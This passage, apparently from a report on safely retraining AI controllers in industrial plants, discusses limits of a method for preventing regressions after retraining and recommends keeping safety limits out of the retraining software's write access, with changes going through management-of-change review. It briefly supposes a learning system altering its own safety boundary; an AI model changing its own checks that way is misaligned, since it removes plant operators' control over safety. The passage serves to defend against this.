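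That would make many retrainings similar to replacements in kind. But the requirement applies to the average over the old task, so negative flips can still occur in rare, dangerous cases. It may also be the wrong requirement once the plant has changed. A small region could also prevent useful learning. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested the method on standard collections of images and text, not on a controller for physical equipment.

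These limits protect the plant only as long as the retraining software cannot change them. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* recommends keeping the authority to change the safety boundary separate from the learning system. In a plant, that would mean storing the limits where the retraining software has no write permission and sending any request to widen them through an ordinary management-of-change review.
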